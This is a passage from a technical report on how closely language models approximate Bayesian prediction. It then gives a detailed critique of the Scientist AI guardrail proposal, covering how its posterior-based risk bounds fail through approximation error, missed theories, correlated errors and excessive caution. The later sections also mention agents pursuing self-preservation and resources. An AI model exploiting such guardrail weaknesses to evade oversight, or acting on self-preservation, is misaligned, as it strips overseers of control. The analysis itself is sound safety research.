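where $J$ is never negative and measures the cost of reading the examples in a single order. Suppose the exact forecast is 0.5, and the model forecasts 0.6 for half of the orders and 0.4 for the rest. The average forecast is exact, but each actual forecast has a gap of about 0.029 bits. This is the sense in which a model can be Bayesian "in expectation".

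Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into each model's forecast to avoid probabilities near zero. After 256 flips, the gap was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion version. Averaging over orders of the flips reduced these gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. With few examples, the models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies. By 256 flips, the Bayesian and raw-frequency forecasts are too similar to tell apart this way.

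A gap of 0.020 bits per flip is large by some standards. If it stayed constant over another 256 flips, it would add 5.1 bits, about as much as the KT estimator's maximum regret over its first 256 flips. The small LSTMs that Mikulik and colleagues trained on coins had an average gap of about 0.0004 bits per flip. Users normally give a model their examples in one order, so they do not benefit from averaging over orders.

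To test whether position encodings cause the sensitivity to order, Chlon and colleagues reset the position numbers within each example in the smaller Qwen model. This cut the variance of its forecasts across orders by a factor of 21 but raised its log loss by 0.02 nats. They also trained small transformers on coin flips with four kinds of position encoding and with none. The forecasts of the network with none did not vary with order, because it combined its inputs in a way that ignores order. Average regret was about 0.002 bits per flip in all five cases, so the encodings caused order sensitivity but did little harm to prediction.

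Some martingale failures have causes other than position encodings. Suppose a predictor ignores order but exaggerates the evidence by squaring the counts. After three heads and one tail, it forecasts heads with probability $9/(9+1)=0.9$. Its expected forecast after one more generated flip is 0.916. Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observed values for each continuation, so the order of those values cannot easily explain the average drift.

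### A wrong prior or a wrong update

A model can forecast badly because its prior is poor, even if it updates correctly, or because it mishandles the evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to distinguish these errors in open models, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Across 50 ways of asking about a coin flip, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly changed the forecasts of models without instruction tuning, which usually gave heads a probability of 60–80%. Showing models actual flips worked better, and three were enough to improve the forecasts considerably, although some error remained after 100.

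Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to the prior, but a moderately wrong prior soon has little effect on the forecast. If the prior is equivalent to having already seen seven heads and three tails, then after 25 heads in 100 real flips the forecast is 32/110, or 0.29, compared with 0.255 under Laplace's rule.

Their own measurements also suggest that the models make errors when updating. They gave the models 50 flips from a coin with bias 0.75, followed by 50 from a coin with bias 0.25, and fitted a rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin has γ = 1. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, which correspond to memories of about eight and two flips. With γ = 0.88, forecasts for a coin with a fixed bias of 0.75 would keep fluctuating with a standard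 deviation of about 0.11, however many flips the model read.

The martingale test would not detect this fault. With γ = 0.5 and starting counts of one head and one tail, the forecast begins at 0.5 and moves to 0.75 after heads or 0.25 after tails, so its average is still 0.5. But the forecast is 0.375 after heads then tails and 0.625 after tails then heads, so a test that reorders the flips would detect the fault.

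Even then, the error might come from the prior rather than the update. Discounting old flips is sensible if the prior allows the coin's bias to change, as it did halfway through these sequences. One set of forecasts may therefore not distinguish poor updating under a fixed-bias prior from reasonable updating under a prior that allows change.

*BASIL* (2025) avoids part of this problem by asking the model for its prior and applying Bayes' rule to the answer. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6, then receives evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Its new probability should be 0.75, whether or not 0.6 was a sensible starting point. The method tests the probabilities that the model reports, which may differ from those that guide its other answers.

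### Tests on newer and larger models

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with biases 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each flipped 100 times. Larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1.

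A prior equivalent to some number of earlier heads and tails can't explain overshooting in both directions, because it pulls every forecast towards the same value. A prior that contains only very unfair coins could, but that would be an odd prior for a model to have learned about coins. Overreaction to evidence seems more likely. Smaller models' forecasts also changed when they received the same flips one per message instead of all in one prompt.

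A model can also infer well without predicting well. In another task, the models read a person's ratings of up to 50 films, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted the rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions were not reliably better. Part of the gap between the models' predictions and those of the exact predictor was unavoidable, because the exact predictor had fuller information about each type.

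Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether models could infer the kind of rule behind a set of examples. In one task, a rule maps the numbers 0 to 15 one-to-one onto the same 16 numbers. With probability 1/2 the rule adds a fixed amount, wrapping round after 15, and otherwise it is a random matching. One example fits both kinds equally well. If a second example shows the same shift, the odds of a fixed shift become 15 to 1, since a random matching would produce that answer only one time in 15.

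Frontier models moved in the right direction on such tasks, but their error was about 55 times that of a 2.8-million-parameter network trained for them. Dalal and colleagues treat this figure as approximate because they had only the probabilities of the five most likely symbols, or small samples of answers, from the frontier models. Most of the other tests needed full access to a model's probabilities and so used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The detailed results of those tests may not apply to the strongest current models.

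### Instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on instructions paired with good answers. This instruction tuning typically still uses log loss, but on a new distribution, so the ideal predictor is now the one that best predicts the answers in the new data. Those answers may contain few long sequences of coin flips, in which case the new loss depends little on how the model forecasts them.

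The answers used for training also affect how closely a model matches a Bayesian predictor. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of Gemma-2 9B that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had fine-tuned to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a model chose among three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. One version had been trained on the user's true choices and the other on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant. On new users, the version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices.

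Log loss on the user's true choices is lowest when the model gives each flight its posterior probability of being chosen, so a model could in principle also learn Bayesian prediction from those choices. But each choice is a single draw that depends on preferences the model doesn't know, whereas the assistant always gives the same recommendation for the same evidence. The assistant's recommendations are therefore probably easier to learn from with limited data. The targets also differ slightly, because the flight with the highest expected value to the user is not always the one the user is most likely to choose.

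Tsvilodub and colleagues found information about the user's preferences in both models' internal activations. Transferring this information from the model trained on the assistant's recommendations to the model trained on true choices improved the second model's choices, but they remained worse than the first model's. The second model therefore seems both to represent the user's preferences less accurately and to use that information less effectively.

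### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward for the model's outputs. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. For a given prompt, the objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the known solution:

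$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. But the reward need not be evidence about anything, and the result is a distribution over outputs, not over the sources that might have produced the prompt.

Suppose the reference model has read three heads in four flips and gives heads the correct probability of 2/3. Developers then reward it with 1 point for guessing the next flip correctly. The expected reward is 2/3 for guessing heads and 1/3 for tails. With β = 0.1, the optimal model guesses heads with probability 0.98. This earns more reward, but the probability no longer forecasts how often the coin lands heads.

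If training has the same effect after every sequence of flips, the model also fails the martingale test, because its expected probability of heads rises from 0.98 to 0.99 after one more generated flip. The larger models in BayesBench made errors in the same direction, though Samanta and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning was the cause.

Comparisons of models with and without post-training give mixed evidence. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in their study, generally did worst. Gupta and colleagues found that instruction tuning was associated with a shorter memory in Llama and Gemma but a longer one in Mistral. The Qwen models that came within 0.02 bits of the exact coin predictor were instruction-tuned, so post-trained models can still match it closely.

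Even the limited Bayesian reading holds only if β is positive and training reaches the optimum. Fan notes that practical methods only approximate this objective. The reading also does not show whether the reference model was close to the posterior predictive for its training text.

A different reward can restore the original target. Suppose the model outputs a probability for each outcome, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Without the penalty, the posterior predictive then maximizes expected reward.

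## Scientist AI: a safety proposal that relies on the match

So far, the only consequence of a mismatch between a network and the Bayesian predictor has been higher log loss. The consequences could be far worse if people used the network to decide which actions an AI system may take. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for this purpose, called Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability of statements such as "this action will cause serious harm" by approximating a Bayesian posterior over explanations of the data. A guardrail would then block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold.

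"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that the greatest dangers come from AI agents, which pursue goals, because self-preservation and control over resources help with almost any goal. Scientist AI would only answer questions. It would have no preferred outcomes and keep no memory between questions.

One part of the system, the world model, would generate causal theories that explain the data. The other, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over those theories. As in Solomonoff induction, a theory's prior would shrink exponentially with its length. Suppose three theories remain plausible when someone asks about a proposed action:

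| Theory | Prior times likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.099. Nearly all of it comes from theory C.

### An objective with the posterior as its optimum

The networks in earlier sections learned from sequences drawn from the task distribution. Nobody can draw theories directly from the posterior, but one can in principle calculate the prior times the likelihood for any given theory. Bengio and colleagues would train on this quantity, using methods that include generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. In a simple objective of this kind, the network gives theory τ a probability $q(\tau)$, and training adjusts $q$ and a constant $Z$ to reduce

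$$\Big(\log\big[Z\,q(\tau)\big]-\log\big[P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)\big]\Big)^2$$

on the theories it tries, where $D$ is the data. If this is zero for every theory, $q$ is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Since $q$ sums to one, it must be the posterior. Similar objectives exist for the inference machine, except on questions whose premise has probability zero, where the answer is undefined.

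The world model can generate as many training examples for the inference machine as computing power allows. A shortage of real data would leave the posterior uncertain, but would not limit how closely the network could match it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect larger networks and more training to keep improving the match.

A unique optimum does not guarantee this, as Raventós and colleagues found when they trained regression networks on long task lists.

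### Theories that training never tries

Bengio and colleagues concede that finite training could miss good theories. If training tries only A and B, the loss is zero whenever $q(A)$ is twice $q(B)$, regardless of the probability the network gives C. If that probability were high, training would soon try C and correct the error, but if it were almost zero, training might never try C, and the network would estimate the risk of harm at about 0.01.

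They compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter: nobody could be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least does not miss those. For smaller errors in the theories it has found, they suggest confidence intervals and stricter risk thresholds. They note that researchers have tried these training methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

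If the likelihoods themselves are too hard to calculate, the inference machine would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. For large molecules, it would favour approximate chemistry over exact quantum physics. That is often sensible, but the same bias could make it underrate a correct theory of how an action causes harm.

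### A bound on the probability of harm

Even the exact average can understate the risk if the true theory has a low posterior. If C is true, an action with a 0.9 chance of causing harm is still allowed under a threshold of 0.1, because the average is 0.099. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the risk using cautious but still plausible theories.

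The rule finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the risk estimate. Here it selects C and gives 0.9. The theorem assumes a countable list of theories that includes the true one with positive prior weight. If the observations are independent draws from one source, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory, so after enough data the rule never underestimates the risk. The theorem does not say how much data is enough.

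An agent's observations are not independent, since its actions affect what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result. When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta w$, where $w$ is its prior.

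The guardrail then works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest harm probability among the theories kept.

If $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the result is an upper bound on the true risk.

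The bound gets weaker as the prior weight of the true theory gets smaller. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. If a theory's prior halves with each bit of its length and the true theory is 100 bits long, α must be below about $4\times10^{-32}$. With α this small, theories that predict harm can block an action until the evidence against them is overwhelming.

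For some theories, that evidence is never available. For example, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

If the true theory has zero prior weight, the bound does not apply. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the closest available theories, which may predict ordinary observations well but still be wrong about harm.

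### The guardrail in a small experiment

An experiment tested the idea on a bandit with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. Each lever had ten known yes-or-no features, and the agent had to learn which features increased the average reward. The 1,024 possible answers were few enough to compute the posterior exactly, so the experiment tested the guardrail rules and not a network's approximation of the posterior.

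In 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were rare. With α near one, it rarely rejected anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. Intermediate values performed much like the ordinary posterior average.

Even a guardrail that calculated risk from the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10% each. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

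### When the posterior is only approximate

The bounds assume the exact posterior, and a very small error can invalidate them. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.0001, but a network gives it 0.000001 and is otherwise accurate. The KL divergence is about 0.0004 nats, similar to the average gap per flip of the small LSTMs trained on coins. But with α = 0.00005, the true theory is excluded from the set of plausible theories, and the guardrail can underestimate the risk. Li and Teng described a similar danger for rare tasks. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem and warn that the set of plausible theories is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

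LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing Scientist AI. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), its main paper on the system's safety, proposes safety margins. If the network's estimate of a risk is always within 0.005 of the posterior probability, accepting only estimates below 0.005 keeps the posterior risk below 0.01. If the error can reach 0.02, no estimate, even zero, is low enough to guarantee this. The margin therefore helps only if someone can bound the error, and the paper leaves an explicit error estimator to future work.

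### Claims, facts and forecasts

A network trained to continue human text may learn to imitate people's goals and mistakes. To avoid this, the 2026 design records most text as claims. A training record might state that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about gravity, while the truth of that claim is a separate, hidden variable. Users would ask about the hidden variable, and the network should output the posterior probability that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for converting text into this form but do not provide an algorithm, and they treat the network's ability to understand such questions as an assumption to test.

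In the short term, the 2025 plan would adapt existing language models as guardrails. Such models can violate Bayesian consistency even on coin flips, so their risk estimates may not be posterior probabilities. The system described in 2026 would not start from a pretrained language model.

A forecast can also change what it forecasts. Publishing a 90% chance of a bank run might cause one, while publishing a 10% chance might prevent one, so either forecast could be accurate if published. The posterior gives the probability of a run after each forecast is published but does not determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to explicit, audited rules outside the network.

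### Whether a network could represent this posterior

The 2026 paper requires a "realizable model class", meaning that at least one correct causal model is among the hypotheses. In this report's terms, that is a well-specified prior, not realizability. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by noting that natural language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model. This is a good reason to expect a correct model to have some prior weight, but that weight could be tiny.

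Realizability is harder to defend. The 2025 paper uses Go to show that a short theory can have consequences that are infeasible to compute, since the rules fit on a page but nobody can calculate perfect play. Judging whether an action is harmful may be just as hard. Because the theories can be programs of any length, an exact match is probably impossible for much the same reason as with Solomonoff's mixture. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior an intractable ideal and claim only that the network would approach it as computing power grows.

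The proposal would also have the system work in steps. A component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, the network would estimate their probabilities, and the system would average over several such explanations. Like written reasoning, this adds computation, but probably not enough for problems such as noisy parity.

### Whether training would get close enough

The 2026 paper assumes that the network converges to the posterior on the questions people ask after deployment, and it does not prove this. It also offers a separate safety argument for networks that have not converged. Bengio and colleagues call a network dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They group networks by training loss and prove that

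$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous network})\le C\,R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group at random initialisation. $C$ limits the factor by which training can increase the share within any group. If $R=10^{-12}$ and $C=10^{10}$, the bound is 1%. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because severe harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, and the guardrail wrongly accepts every turn. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a network for the consequences of its answers.

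The theorem does not assume independent errors, and real errors may not be independent. A network that missed theory C would underestimate the risk of every action that is dangerous for the reason C describes. The paper concedes that dangerous networks could be much more common if harmful errors align with the ways networks of similar loss typically differ. It does not establish that $R$ is small for any specific harm. Finding many dangerous networks with similar losses would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

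The definition of danger also depends on the risk the posterior assigns. If the data do not reveal a hazard, the exact posterior may underestimate it too. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe.

### Actions unlike the training data

A guardrail has to judge actions that nobody has taken. The exact posterior can do this by averaging the predictions of the remaining theories, and its forecast reflects the uncertainty when they disagree. A trained network's answer is reliable only if training covered similar questions. An agent makes this harder because its actions lead to new situations, in which it proposes further actions, so the questions the guardrail must answer depend on the agent.

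The proposal can address this problem better than training on a fixed body of text, because its world model can simulate rare and dangerous situations. The 2026 design also reserves a minimum share of training for questions about harm. The system could also spend more computation on difficult questions and reject questions with very improbable premises. But simulations can only show what the known theories predict. If the world model has missed C, no number of examples generated from A and B will teach the network about the danger.

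Bengio and colleagues also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, and they argue that generalising to deployment then becomes an optimisation problem. This is true of the target posterior, which already covers new situations. But their convergence assumption already includes the network's accuracy on deployment questions, so it cannot be evidence for that accuracy. They acknowledge that a network could remain overconfident on rare questions, and their guarantees do not cover deliberately misleading ones.

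*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. A guardrail could still be useful, because the error could be to block something harmless. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI to anticipate risks, alongside independent verification and operational controls, so that safety would not depend on Scientist AI's estimates alone.
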